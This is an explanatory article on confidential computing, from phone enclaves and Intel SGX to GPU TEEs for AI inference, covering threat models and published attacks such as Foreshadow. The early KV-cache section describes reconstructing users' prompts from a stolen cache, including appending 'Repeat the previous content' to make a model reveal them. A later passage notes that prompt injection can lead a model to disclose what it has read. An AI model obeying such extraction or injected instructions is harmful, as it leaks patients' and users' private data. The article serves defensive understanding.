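# Secure enclaves and confidential computing: from phone chips to Intel SGX and Nvidia GPUs for AI inference

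## What a trusted execution environment protects, and from whom

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's computer while keeping that computer's owner from reading or altering the data the program works on. The chip walls off a trusted execution environment (TEE), a place to run code that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should not be able to read or change. It also signs evidence of what is running there, so that a distant user can check. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, includes both the hardware and the evidence in its definition (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that switching on the hardware protection without ever checking the evidence therefore does not count as confidential computing. Chip makers first put TEEs into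 phones, then into PC and server processors, and since 2023 into the GPUs (graphics processors) that run most large AI models.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model on a cloud company's server to summarise a patient's record. The hospital sends the record over an encrypted connection. Software on the server decrypts it, splits it into tokens (word fragments) and places them in main memory. The tokens then go to the GPU, whose memory already holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The GPU produces the summary token by token, and the summary passes back through main memory before software encrypts it and sends it to the hospital. Between decrypting the record and encrypting the summary, the server holds the record, the summary and the weights unencrypted in memory.

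The key-value (KV) cache can also reveal the prompt. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the server stores so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts from a stolen cache, using a copy of the model's weights. At each position in the prompt, their attack runs the model on batches of candidate tokens, starting with the most likely, and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen one. The correct token's entry is closer than the others in its batch by more than three standard deviations. Once the attack finds that token, it moves to the next position. The researchers also recovered prompts with a simpler method, in which they appended an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and had the model respond.

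Luo and colleagues note that services almost always leave the cache unencrypted, because it often runs to gigabytes and encrypting it would slow every reply. Other intermediate state also leaks. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a case similar to the hospital's, in which a 4,112-token medical consultation was largely recoverable from a middle layer of the model Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

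### Who can read it

Cloud companies divide each physical server among customers using virtual machines, which are created and managed by host software called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, this access is unrestricted even when the customer encrypts both disks and network traffic. An administrator who controls the hypervisor has the same access, as does an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password. The AI company Cohere tells its customers in its *Security Model* that, without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. A technician in the data centre can bypass the software by accessing the memory modules or the wiring directly.

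Customers sharing a machine, usually called tenants, should have no access to one another's data, but flaws sometimes expose it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that one program could recover data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast working area, and could follow another user's chat session from a separate container. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination.

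Sharing a KV cache between customers can also expose their prompts. Some services reuse cached entries when two prompts begin the same way, and *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker can send guesses, see which ones trigger reuse, and piece together somebody else's prompt. Luo and colleagues doubt that this is practical. Common serving software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block at once, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows some 10<sup>80</sup> possible blocks. However, their figure assumes that the attacker guesses blindly. An attacker who knows the template for a hospital letter, for example, has far fewer blocks to try.

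### Data in use, and the terms needed to discuss it

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. It works well for data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network. Ordinary encryption fails for data in use, because a processor needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply them, and running a language model consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of the computation.

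A TEE shrinks the area in which data exists unencrypted. In the server processors that ANSSI describes, the chip decrypts data as it arrives from memory, processes it, and encrypts the result on its way back out. The key stays in the hardware and no host software can obtain it, so an administrator who dumps the server's memory gets encrypted data.

A trusted execution environment provides confidentiality, which means outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity, which means they cannot change anything unnoticed. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires integrity for the code as well as the data. An attacker who could alter the code would not need to break the encryption, since one added line could send a patient's record elsewhere.

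Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written, not an old one that an attacker has put back. Suppose the program adds a penicillin allergy to the record. Without this guarantee, an attacker who copied the encrypted block a minute earlier can restore it without being able to read it. The old block still decrypts correctly, so the program reads a record without the allergy. The consortium says the degree of protection against such replay and rollback attacks depends on the chip.

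Checking what runs inside a TEE takes two more tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input gives a different fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. A measurement is a hash of the code and settings loaded into a TEE. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the message unchanged. All later checks start from the chip's root of trust, which is a key and some unchangeable code built into the chip. In remote attestation, the chip signs its measurements, and the hospital compares them with the values it expects before it sends the record.

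Measuring a program does not hide its code. As ANSSI warns, the host loads the program into memory unencrypted, so the host can read any password written into it. Secrets have to be sent after the program's measurement has been successfully checked.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary rented server, it includes the processor, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and everything in the customer's own virtual machine. A TEE removes the host's software from the base, and with it a great deal of code in which one bug could expose every customer. The processor, its firmware and the software inside the TEE remain. A smaller base generally means fewer places for a mistake that breaks the protection, but Wang and Oswald (2024) caution against ranking two designs by size alone in *Confidential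 Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model states which attackers a system should withstand. Confidential computing has an unusually pessimistic threat model, in which the host itself may be an attacker, but its security goals are rather modest. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to ensure that attacks by a machine's owner are not "economically or logically viable", but does not claim to make them impossible. It concedes that a national intelligence service may judge viability differently from a criminal.

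| Attacker | What they can do on an ordinary server | Position in the usual threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Exploit weak isolation, shared caches and timing | Covered, apart from many side channels |
| Administrator, or an intruder with the same rights | Read and change a virtual machine's memory, alter programs before they start | Covered; the main case |
| Technician with access to the server | Tap or rewrite memory, attach devices | Disputed |
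| Laboratory that opens the chip package | Probe the circuits for keys | Excluded |
| Chip maker or one of its suppliers | Copy keys or plant a flaw during manufacture | Excluded |
| Anyone who controls the machine's resources | Stop the service | Excluded |

The technician's row matters most to the hospital, and here the definitions do not match the products. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis includes "basic" physical attacks in its scope, such as extracting data from memory modules, monitoring the wires and plugging in hostile devices. It excludes only long or invasive attacks, such as scraping a chip. But ANSSI reported in 2025 that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. For example, when researchers reported an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines that needed access to the motherboard, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical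 Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its published threat model. By 2026 the consortium was also saying that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and relies partly on the security of the data centre.

But the cloud company runs the data centre. A TEE gives a hospital real protection against one rogue administrator, but a hospital that distrusts the whole company still depends on that company for the physical security of the servers. In that case, ANSSI advises against confidential computing and recommends a provider the customer trusts, or dedicated hardware in a controlled building. Attacks through memory modules, described in a later section, lend some support to this advice.

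Excluding denial of service is less contentious. The host allocates processor time, memory and network capacity and can withhold them at any time, as Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation. It could therefore interrupt the hospital's service without exposing its records. Powell (2022) explains in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that AMD's design trusts the cloud provider for availability, but not for confidentiality or integrity.

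Side channels leak information through timing, power use or patterns of memory access. The consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that does one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1, so an observer who can measure the power draw can work out the key without reading any memory. The programmer can fix this leak by adding a dummy operation for each 0. According to ANSSI, vendors exclude several kinds of side channel from the attacks they commit to preventing, so software developers must provide part of the protection.

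### What happens inside the boundary

A TEE does not protect against flaws in the program it runs. If the hospital's summarising service has a weak password, or writes each prompt to a log that an outsider can fetch, the record can leak even though the hardware is working correctly. The Confidential Computing Consortium explicitly places such flaws out of scope, including those in the operating system inside a confidential virtual machine. A TEE also does not prevent the model itself from leaking data. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that a TEE cannot stop prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document lead a model to disclose what it has read.

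Protected programs need more care than ordinary ones. An operating system normally trusts its hardware, but inside a TEE the untrusted host supplies the clock, the disks, the network and sometimes the randomness the program uses to make its keys. Reshetova and Bilbao list a false time and tampered randomness among the inputs a host could use to attack.

Design decisions can also undo the protection. Luo and colleagues describe fast inference systems that move the KV cache out of the TEE, unencrypted, into ordinary memory or storage because it is so large. Such a service can pass every hardware check even though its operator has what it needs to reconstruct each prompt from the cache. Customers therefore have to ask where the cache is stored as well as whether the service uses a TEE.

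### Users' prompts and developers' weights

Two parties in AI inference want to protect different things. The hospital wants to hide the record and the summary from whoever operates the server. The model's developer wants to hide the weights from whoever hosts them, whether that is a cloud company or a customer running the model on its own premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add the cloud company as a third party, which wants to be able to show that it can see neither the hospital's data nor the weights. They assume that none of the three trusts the others.

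The two protections are independent. A service can keep the developer's weights encrypted until they reach the TEE but decrypt every prompt when it enters the cloud company's systems, which protects the developer but not the hospital. A buyer therefore can't tell much from the word "confidential" until the seller states whose secrets the service protects.

The stakes also differ, because prompts leak one conversation at a time, whereas a single theft can expose all of a model's weights permanently. A RAND report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose dangerous capabilities would make theft by a state especially harmful. In its announcement *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic lists weight security as the first of its two main reasons for adopting the technique.

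A service that protects both parties runs one program that decrypts both parties' secrets, so each party needs to verify what that program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to read its source code and confirm that the running version was built from that code, for example by each building it and comparing the results. If only the developer builds it, the hospital cannot rule out an extra function that copies prompts.

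Homomorphic encryption computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the hospital would not have to trust the chip to keep its record secret, but the method is very slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, needed 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a small model. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, took 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight newer workstation GPUs. An H100 processes the same amount of unencrypted text in a fraction of a second. Running the model inside the hospital keeps the record away from the cloud, and ANSSI considers a local setup more secure in general. But the hospital must then buy and run the GPUs, and the developer of a closed model would have to hand over the weights. If the hospital trusts a chip maker instead,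 it can use rented machines at near ordinary speed, but, as Wang and Oswald observe, security then depends on the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

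## Secure enclaves in phones

A phone's main operating system runs apps from thousands of developers, so phone makers keep the most sensitive keys, such as those that decrypt the phone's storage, where that system cannot read them. One way is to divide a single processor into a normal and a secure world, as Arm's TrustZone does. Arm added TrustZone to its processor designs in 2003, according to *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization* (Mann, 2018). Another way is to use a separate security processor with its own boot code and keys, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, introduced with the iPhone 5s in 2013, or Google's Titan M, introduced with the Pixel 3 in 2018.

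### TrustZone: one processor, two worlds

A processor with TrustZone alternates between a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system and a few trusted applications. These applications do jobs such as managing keys and enforcing copy protection on films. According to the chip maker Microchip, sharing one core saves the silicon area and power that a dedicated security processor would need.

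Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains how an Android app requests a service from the secure world. The app's software library puts a request into memory that both worlds can read, and a driver then executes a special instruction that switches the core to the monitor, the most privileged software on the chip. The monitor saves the core's registers, flips the bit that marks the current world, and starts the trusted operating system. The trusted application reads the request and carries it out, and the core returns to Android by the same route. Because malicious software could have swapped the request while it was in shared memory, Arm tells developers to check every request inside the secure world.

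Every memory access carries a bit that marks it as secure or non-secure. A controller in front of the main memory divides the memory into regions, up to nine in one Arm product, and blocks non-secure accesses to the secure ones. Secure software can read and write both secure and non-secure regions.

The secure world typically has a couple of hundred kilobytes of working memory on the chip. Anything larger has to go into separate memory chips, which Arm concedes are easier for an attacker to read or modify. TrustZone has no built-in memory encryption, as Wang and Oswald note, so data in those chips is unencrypted unless the phone maker adds its own encryption.

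### The Secure Enclave and Titan M

The Secure Enclave is on the same chip as the iPhone's main processor, but nothing else runs on its core. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, part of the company's Platform Security guide, this helps prevent side-channel attacks in which a hostile program shares a core with its target. The Enclave starts from its own boot ROM, code that nobody can change after manufacture. The main processor sends it an operating system called sepOS. The boot ROM copies sepOS into protected memory, checks its hash and signature, and starts it only if both are valid. Otherwise the Enclave is unusable until the chip resets.

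Each chip also holds a unique key, the UID, in fuses that the factory sets once. Since the A9 chip of 2015, the Enclave has generated this key itself during manufacture, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. sepOS can use the UID only through the encryption hardware and cannot read it.

The Enclave keeps its working data in the phone's ordinary memory chips, so Apple had to protect that data from anyone with access to the chips. At each startup, the boot ROM generates a random key for a circuit called the Memory Protection Engine. When the Enclave writes a block of data, the engine encrypts it and stores it with an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can compute without the key. When the Enclave reads the block back, the engine checks the tag before decrypting. If the tag does not match, the Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts.

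Tags alone do not provide freshness, because an attacker can put back an old block together with its old tag. Since the A11 chip of 2017, the engine has therefore included a one-off number in each block's tag and changed it with every write. To stop an attacker from restoring the old number as well, the engine protects all the numbers with a tree in which each level is used to check the one below, and it keeps the top of the tree in memory inside the Enclave. Every write updates the path from the block to the top, and every read verifies it, which gives the Enclave the freshness that TrustZone lacks in external memory.

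Google's Titan M is a separate chip. *Building a Titan* (Modadugu and Richardson, 2018) describes a small Arm processor with 64 kilobytes of memory that shares no caches, memory or storage with the rest of the phone. The chip checks its firmware against a public key built into the silicon, and the keys it generates for itself never leave it. Direct wires from the phone's side buttons prevent a remote attacker from faking a button press. Google designed the chip so that even Google cannot install new firmware without the owner's cooperation, which protects owners from a rogue or coerced employee.

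### Unlocking a phone, step by step

Suppose a thief types a guess into a locked iPhone. On models first released since autumn 2020, the following happens:

1. The Secure Enclave combines the guess with the UID in a calculation that takes about 80 milliseconds. The thief cannot copy the storage and try passcodes on a faster computer, because the UID exists only in this chip.
2. The Enclave sends the result to the Secure Storage Component, a tamper-detecting part with its own key. This component stores a random number and a check value from when the owner set the passcode, along with a counter.
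3. The component adds one to the counter before it checks anything. If the count exceeds the limit, ten on an iPhone, it erases the stored values, and after that even the right passcode cannot recover the data.
4. Otherwise the component uses the Enclave's result, the random number and its own key to compute a new check value and a secret. If the check value is wrong, it keeps the secret. If it matches, the component gives the secret to the Enclave and resets the counter to zero.
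5. The Enclave uses the secret to get at the keys for the owner's files. It encrypts each file key before passing it to the main processor, which forwards it to a decryption circuit between the flash storage and main memory. The main processor gets the decrypted file but never sees the unencrypted key.

The Enclave also makes the thief wait after wrong guesses. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* lists delays that rise from one minute after the fourth wrong guess to eight hours after the ninth, and total more than twelve hours. Restarting the phone only restarts the current delay.

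Apple calculates that trying every six-character passcode of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years at 80 milliseconds each. But a six-digit passcode has only a million possibilities, and a thief could try them all in about 22 hours at that speed, so most owners depend on the counter to limit guesses. The counter goes up before the passcode is checked, so a thief who cuts the power as soon as a guess fails has still used up that guess.

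Titan M stores secrets and limits guesses in a similar way, through an interface called Weaver. For phones that rely on TrustZone, Arm suggests that the secure world use a key fused into the chip to decrypt the storage key, then place the decrypted key in a register that Android cannot read.

### What attackers have broken

Most documented TrustZone breaks exploit mistakes in the secure world's software. *LightEMU* found 180 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in its 2023 survey of the US government's vulnerability database. A flaw in one trusted application mostly affects that application, while a flaw in the trusted operating system can expose the entire phone.

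Attackers can also use a minor flaw to reach a major one. *ReZone* (2022) describes an attack on phones with Qualcomm chips that starts with a bug in the trusted application for Widevine, Google's copy protection for video. From inside that application, the attacker uses a bug in the trusted operating system to take it over. The attacker, who started in the normal world, then has the secure world's access to all of the phone's memory.

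The secure world's privileges can make Android less secure. A trusted application often reads from or writes to a buffer supplied by an Android app. In the Boomerang attacks, which *Aster* (2024) summarises, a malicious app with no special privileges supplies the address of memory it isn't allowed to access, and the trusted application accesses that memory for it. The app can then read and write any memory in the normal world, including Android's own.

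Fixing such bugs doesn't help if an attacker can reinstall the old software. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, found that phones from Google, Samsung and Huawei accepted old versions of trusted software, because those versions still carried valid signatures and the phones did not properly check whether a newer version had replaced them. Arm recommends preventing this with a hardware counter that can only go up, which lets the phone reject any version below the current count.

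Other attacks exploit the hardware that the two worlds share. "CLKSCREW" describes an attack in which software manipulates the processor's voltage and frequency until the secure world makes calculation errors. This allowed the attackers to extract secret keys and bypass signature checks. Another attack used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to extract keys from secure memory. Apple's Enclave has circuits that stop its clock if the voltage or frequency leaves a safe range.

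Apple's best-known hardware flaws are in the boot ROM of the main processor. The checkm8 exploit of 2019 affects the A5 to A11 chips, and in June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which affects the A12 and A13. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the newer flaw to the USB controller, which stores incoming eight-byte packets and moves its write position back 24 bytes after every three. But the controller also accepts shorter packets that advance the position by only four bytes. Three of those advance it 12 bytes, so moving back 24 puts it 12 bytes before the start of the buffer. An attacker can repeat this to move backwards through memory and overwrite data that the boot code depends on. The A14 and later chips appear to restrict where the controller can write.

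To exploit the BootROM flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, an attacker must have the phone in hand, put it into a recovery mode called DFU and connect a cheap microcontroller board. They can then start the phone with software that Apple never signed. Apple cannot fully fix the flaw with an update because the vulnerable code is permanent (Mascellino, 2026, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*).

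But neither exploit on its own gives a thief the owner's passcode-protected files. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, said that an attacker using checkm8 still needs the PIN or fingerprint to reach what the Secure Enclave protects. The Enclave has its own boot ROM, and from the A10 chip onward its encryption hardware blocks access to passcode-protected data when the phone boots from DFU mode. Paradigm Shift warns that control of the main boot code could open new routes to the Enclave, though Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* reports that the firm has not demonstrated one. These cases support Apple's decision to separate the processors, but they provide little evidence of how well the Enclave's own code would withstand a direct attack.

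### Why servers needed a different design

| | Phone enclave | Server TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside | Chosen by the phone or chip maker | Any tenant's |
| Protects | The phone's owner | The tenant renting the machine |
| Main attacker | A thief or a malicious app | The machine's owner |
| Basis for trusting the code | The maker's signature | A measurement that the tenant checks |
| Memory needed | Often kilobytes | Gigabytes for a language model |

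Phone enclaves and confidential computing on servers both have to withstand an attacker who may hold the hardware. A phone thief has one locked device and can't get the keys to its files without the passcode, which the thief doesn't know. A cloud company has more access because its servers are unlocked and running. While a server summarises a hospital's record, for example, the company controls the power supply, the memory modules and the host software. It can also practise attacks on as many identical machines as it likes.

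Chip and phone makers develop TrustZone's trusted applications together with the device, according to Arm's guide to its newer server design, also called *Learn the architecture* (2022). Makers still decide what to isolate on phones. In November 2026, for example, Apple explained how its Secure Exclaves keep camera and microphone data away from the main operating system (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Reveals How Secure Exclaves Shield Camera and Microphone Data*). A cloud server has to accept programs from customers who trust neither one another nor the host. TrustZone was not built for such outside code, and Mordaunt (2026), in *Confidential Computing on Arm*, argues that its single, fixed secure world cannot accommodate these customers' programs.

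If a cloud company put two hospitals' programs into one secure world, only the trusted operating system would keep them apart, and attackers have taken over that layer on Qualcomm phones. *Offline Model Guard* (2020) calls the isolation between trusted applications rather weak and warns that each added application gives attackers more to attack. Arm's newer design instead gives each tenant a Realm, a protected virtual machine whose memory neither the hypervisor nor the secure world can read.

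**Remote attestation.** A phone can rely on its maker's signature, because the maker supplies all the code in the enclave and the owner has chosen to trust that maker. A server chip cannot check tenants' programs this way, because its maker has never seen them. The tenant also connects over a network, so the cloud company could pretend to run a TEE while running ordinary software. Arm says the tenant therefore needs to know that the hardware is genuine and not a simulation, that the program loaded without tampering, and that any debugging mode that could leak secrets is off.

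The iPhone already has part of this mechanism. Since the A10, its hardware has mixed a hash of the running sepOS into certain keys, so a modified sepOS gets different keys. Apple also uses these keys to verify the sepOS version when a device contacts some Apple services. In that case Apple is checking its own code on its own hardware, whereas a cloud tenant has to check its code on someone else's hardware. Apple also had to solve that problem for users of Private Cloud Compute, its cloud AI service.

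A language model with eight billion weights, such as Llama-3-8B, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, around 250,000 times Titan M's memory. That is too much to fit in a small secure area on a chip, so the data has to go into memory modules that the machine's owner can reach, and the processor has to encrypt it. A tree of checks like the Secure Enclave's can add freshness, but its overhead grows with the memory. If each entry covers eight below it, for example, protecting 64 times as much memory adds two levels of checks. Intel's SGX, the first of the server designs covered below, ran into this overhead.

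Tenants also come and go, so a server cannot permanently reserve protected memory, as TrustZone usually does. On Arm's newer processors, a table assigns each page of memory to a world, and only the monitor can change it. The hardware checks the table on every access, so a hypervisor that tries to read a Realm's page gets an error. When the tenant leaves, the firmware wipes the pages before returning them to the host.

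## Intel SGX: enclaves inside an application

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program set aside part of its own memory as an enclave, which the operating system, the hypervisor and the rest of the program cannot read. Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its Skylake processors for PCs. Unlike TrustZone, SGX let outside developers write their own enclaves and let a remote user check an enclave's measurement before sending it any data.

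In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes medical images. The enclave contains only the code that decrypts an image, processes it and encrypts the result. The code that receives and stores uploads stays outside because it handles only encrypted files. Users had to vouch for much more software with the original TPM, an earlier security chip on the motherboard, because its attestation covered everything running on the computer.

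### How the processor guards the memory

An SGX machine reserves a block of main memory for enclaves and divides it into pages of 4 kilobytes. The processor keeps a table of these pages that no software can read. For each page, the table records which enclave owns it, the address the enclave must use to reach it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. If software outside the enclaves tries to access this memory, the processor returns only 1s for reads and ignores writes. Devices such as network cards cannot access it either. An enclave can read the ordinary memory of the program around it but must treat the contents as untrusted.

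The operating system still decides which enclave gets which pages and manages the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in memory. This arrangement meant that existing systems needed few changes, but it also let a hostile operating system tamper with the tables. For example, it could swap two entries so that an enclave calling one function would run another. To prevent this, the processor compares every translation with its own table and blocks the access if the addresses differ. The processor does not hide which pages the enclave is using, and attackers soon exploited that.

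### An enclave's life

The untrusted operating system also builds the enclave, while the processor keeps a record of what it loads. Intel (2016) lists the instructions involved:

1. ECREATE turns a free page into the enclave's control page, which holds its address range, its settings and the unfinished measurement.
2. EADD copies a page of code or data from ordinary memory into protected memory and enters it in the processor's table.
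3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of that page to the measurement, so the operating system runs it 16 times per page.
4. EINIT completes the measurement and compares it with the value in a certificate signed by the developer. If the values match and the signature is valid, the processor marks the enclave as ready to run. In the original SGX, nobody can add pages after this point.

The finished enclave has two identities, its measurement and a hash of the developer's public key. At first, the enclave also needed a launch token from another enclave written by Intel. Costan and Devadas objected that this requirement let Intel, with its near-monopoly on PC and server processors, choose which companies could sell protected software. Intel later added a feature that lets a machine's owner control launches instead.

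A program enters its enclave with the EENTER instruction, which jumps to an entry point that the developer fixed in advance, so the caller can't skip a password check by jumping to the code after it. The EEXIT instruction leaves the enclave. The developer's code must clear the processor's registers before exiting, or the program outside can read whatever the enclave left in them.

An interrupt, such as one from a network card, can arrive at any moment. Before passing control to the operating system, the processor saves the registers inside the enclave's own memory and overwrites them with fixed values. The ERESUME instruction later restores the registers, and the enclave continues where it stopped. When the enclave's work is done, the operating system frees its pages with EREMOVE.

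An enclave in debug mode lets outside tools read and change most of its memory, so a remote user has to check that debug mode is off, as well as checking the measurement.

### What one changed byte does

Suppose the hospital's summarising service has a tiny enclave of three pages. Its measurement is a running SHA-256 hash, which carries a 32-byte state from each piece of input to the next. The hash takes in a record of the enclave's size and then, for each page, a record of its position and permissions followed by its contents in 16 chunks, making 48 chunks in total.

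Before loading the enclave, the host changes byte 5,000, counting from zero, which is at position 904 in the second page, in that page's fourth chunk. The host changes the byte from 74 in hexadecimal, Intel's code for a short "jump if equal", to 75, the code for "jump if not equal". A check that released summaries only to the hospital now releases them to everyone except the hospital.

The hash's state is the same as before up to the third chunk of the second page. It differs from the fourth chunk on, and so does the final measurement. You can't tell from the new value how small the change was. For example, "Hello" and "hello" differ by a single bit, but their SHA-256 hashes start with 185f8db3 and 2cf24dba.

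If the host presents the developer's certificate with the altered enclave, EINIT fails because the measurements do not match. SGX does not stop the machine's owner from running any code in an enclave, so the host can instead sign the altered enclave with its own key, and the enclave will start. But the hospital then sees a measurement and a signer it doesn't recognise, and does not send the record.

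The measurement also covers only what the developer chose to hash. A developer can leave a page's contents out of the measurement, for instance when the page is empty working space. The enclave must then overwrite that page before relying on anything in it.

### Sealed storage

An enclave starts without secrets and receives them only after a remote user has checked its measurement. Repeating that exchange after each restart would be tedious, and the enclave may also need to keep data it has produced itself.

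Sealed storage solves this by encrypting data so that only the same enclave can reopen it. The enclave runs the EGETKEY instruction, which derives a key from a secret fused into the chip and from the enclave's measurement. The enclave encrypts the data with this key and gives the result to the operating system to store. After a restart, the same code on the same chip gets the same key. The enclave with the changed byte gets a different key, so it cannot open the file.

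A legitimate bug fix also changes the measurement and therefore the sealing key, which would lock the hospital out of its own data after every update. Developers can instead base the sealing key on their signing key, a product number and a security version. A newer version can then derive the keys of older ones, but not the reverse, so a host that reinstalls a version with a known flaw can't use it to open data that the repaired version sealed. With this option, the hospital has to trust every enclave the developer signs for that product, including future ones.

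The host can give the enclave an older version of a sealed file, because sealing does not guarantee freshness. To detect this, the enclave needs a counter stored where the host cannot reset it.

### The first memory encryption engine

Enclave pages sit in ordinary memory modules, where a technician could read them with a probe if they were not encrypted. Intel therefore placed an encryption engine between the processor's caches and the memory. Shay Gueron of Intel published the engine's design in 2016.

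The engine works on 64-byte blocks. Each block has a 56-bit counter that increases with every write, and a 56-bit authentication tag. Both the encryption and the tag depend on the counter, so writing the same data twice produces different encrypted blocks. The counters are the bottom level of a tree like the one Apple later built into the Secure Enclave. The engine puts them in groups of eight, and each group's tag depends on a counter one level up. If any check fails, the engine locks the memory until the machine restarts.

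For 96 MB of data, the tags take up 12 MB and the counters another 12 MB. The tree levels above the counters need 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB, and the last 3 KB fit on the chip. Intel reserved 128 MB in all, which left about 93 MB for enclave pages after further bookkeeping. Reading a block could also require reading several levels of the tree. Some later chips for PCs and small servers had 256 MB or more of reserved memory.

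An enclave could be larger than this, because the operating system could move pages out to ordinary memory and back. Costan and Devadas describe how the processor keeps this safe:

- It encrypts each outgoing page, adds a tag and stores an eight-byte version number in a protected page that holds 512 of them. The page can return only if its tag matches that number, so the operating system cannot bring back an old copy.
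- Before a page leaves, the operating system has to interrupt every core that is running the enclave, so that none of them still holds a translation to the old location. It can do this for a batch of pages at once.

Programs that kept moving pages in and out ran far slower than those that fitted.

### Scalable SGX

In 2021 Intel brought SGX to its mainstream servers with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors. The largest models each protected 512 GB of memory, or a terabyte in a two-processor server, while cheaper models protected 8 or 64 GB. By the calculation above, tags and counters for 512 GB would have taken up about 137 GB more, and the tree would have needed about four more levels. Intel dropped the tree, counters and tags.

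| | First SGX (2015) | Scalable SGX (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | PCs and small servers | Mainstream servers |
| Protected memory | 128 MB, about 93 MB of it usable | Up to 512 GB per processor |
| Same data written twice to one address | Different ciphertext each time | Identical ciphertext |
| Old block put back through the memory wiring | The engine locks the memory | The block decrypts normally |

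The new engine encrypts each block of memory using only the key, the address and the data. The processor still prevents software on the host from reading or replacing enclave pages, because it denies access before encryption is involved. The firmware also checks at startup that no two addresses lead to the same memory cell, since software could use such a pair to bypass the processor's restriction.

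Scalable SGX is much easier to attack than the original SGX for anyone who can reach the memory wiring. They can restore old data unnoticed and learn which ciphertext stands for which value by watching what repeats. In 2025, researchers did this using small boards called interposers, in attacks named WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel repeated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about a follow-up attack on newer memory. The original engine was built to resist this kind of attacker, so customers who moved to the larger enclaves gave up that protection.

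### Attacks that need only software

In 2015, before SGX machines were widely available, Xu, Cui and Peinado described attacks they called controlled-channel attacks. In these attacks, a hostile operating system marks all of an enclave's pages as inaccessible. Each time the enclave touches one, the processor reports a fault and gives the page's address, but not the exact position within the page. The operating system then makes that page accessible, blocks the previous one and waits for the next fault.

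The resulting list of pages can reveal the data. A spell checker's dictionary, for instance, spans many memory pages, and the program accesses different pages to look up different words. The researchers tested the method on earlier systems that, like SGX, shielded programs from their operating system. In a single run of each program, they recovered text from a spell checker and a font renderer, and the outlines of pictures from an image decoder.

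Intel has no general fix, since the operating system has to manage the pages. Developers are expected to write code that accesses the same pages regardless of the data, which is hard for a large program. Intel later added AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave respond after an interrupt. AEX-Notify mainly hinders a finer-grained version of the attack, in which the host interrupts the enclave after every instruction.

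**Foreshadow**, the attack that did the most damage to SGX's reputation, came in August 2018. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs later instructions before it has finished checking earlier ones and discards the results if a check fails.

The attacker first gets the secret into the L1 cache, the core's smallest and fastest store, which holds data unencrypted. The operating system can do this by moving an enclave page out and back in, without running the enclave. The attacker then marks the page as absent in the page table, because an ordinary read would return only 1s, and tries to read a byte from it. Affected processors raise a fault, but before it takes effect they pass the real byte from the L1 cache to the next instructions. Those instructions use the byte to pick one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and load it. The processor then cancels the effects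 of these instructions, but the chosen place stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places, and the fastest gives the value of the byte.

The researchers used Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from Intel's enclave for signing reports. With that key, they could make an ordinary program pass for a genuine enclave on a genuine chip. An attacker with the key from one machine could therefore deceive users who had never sent that machine any data, until Intel stopped accepting the key.

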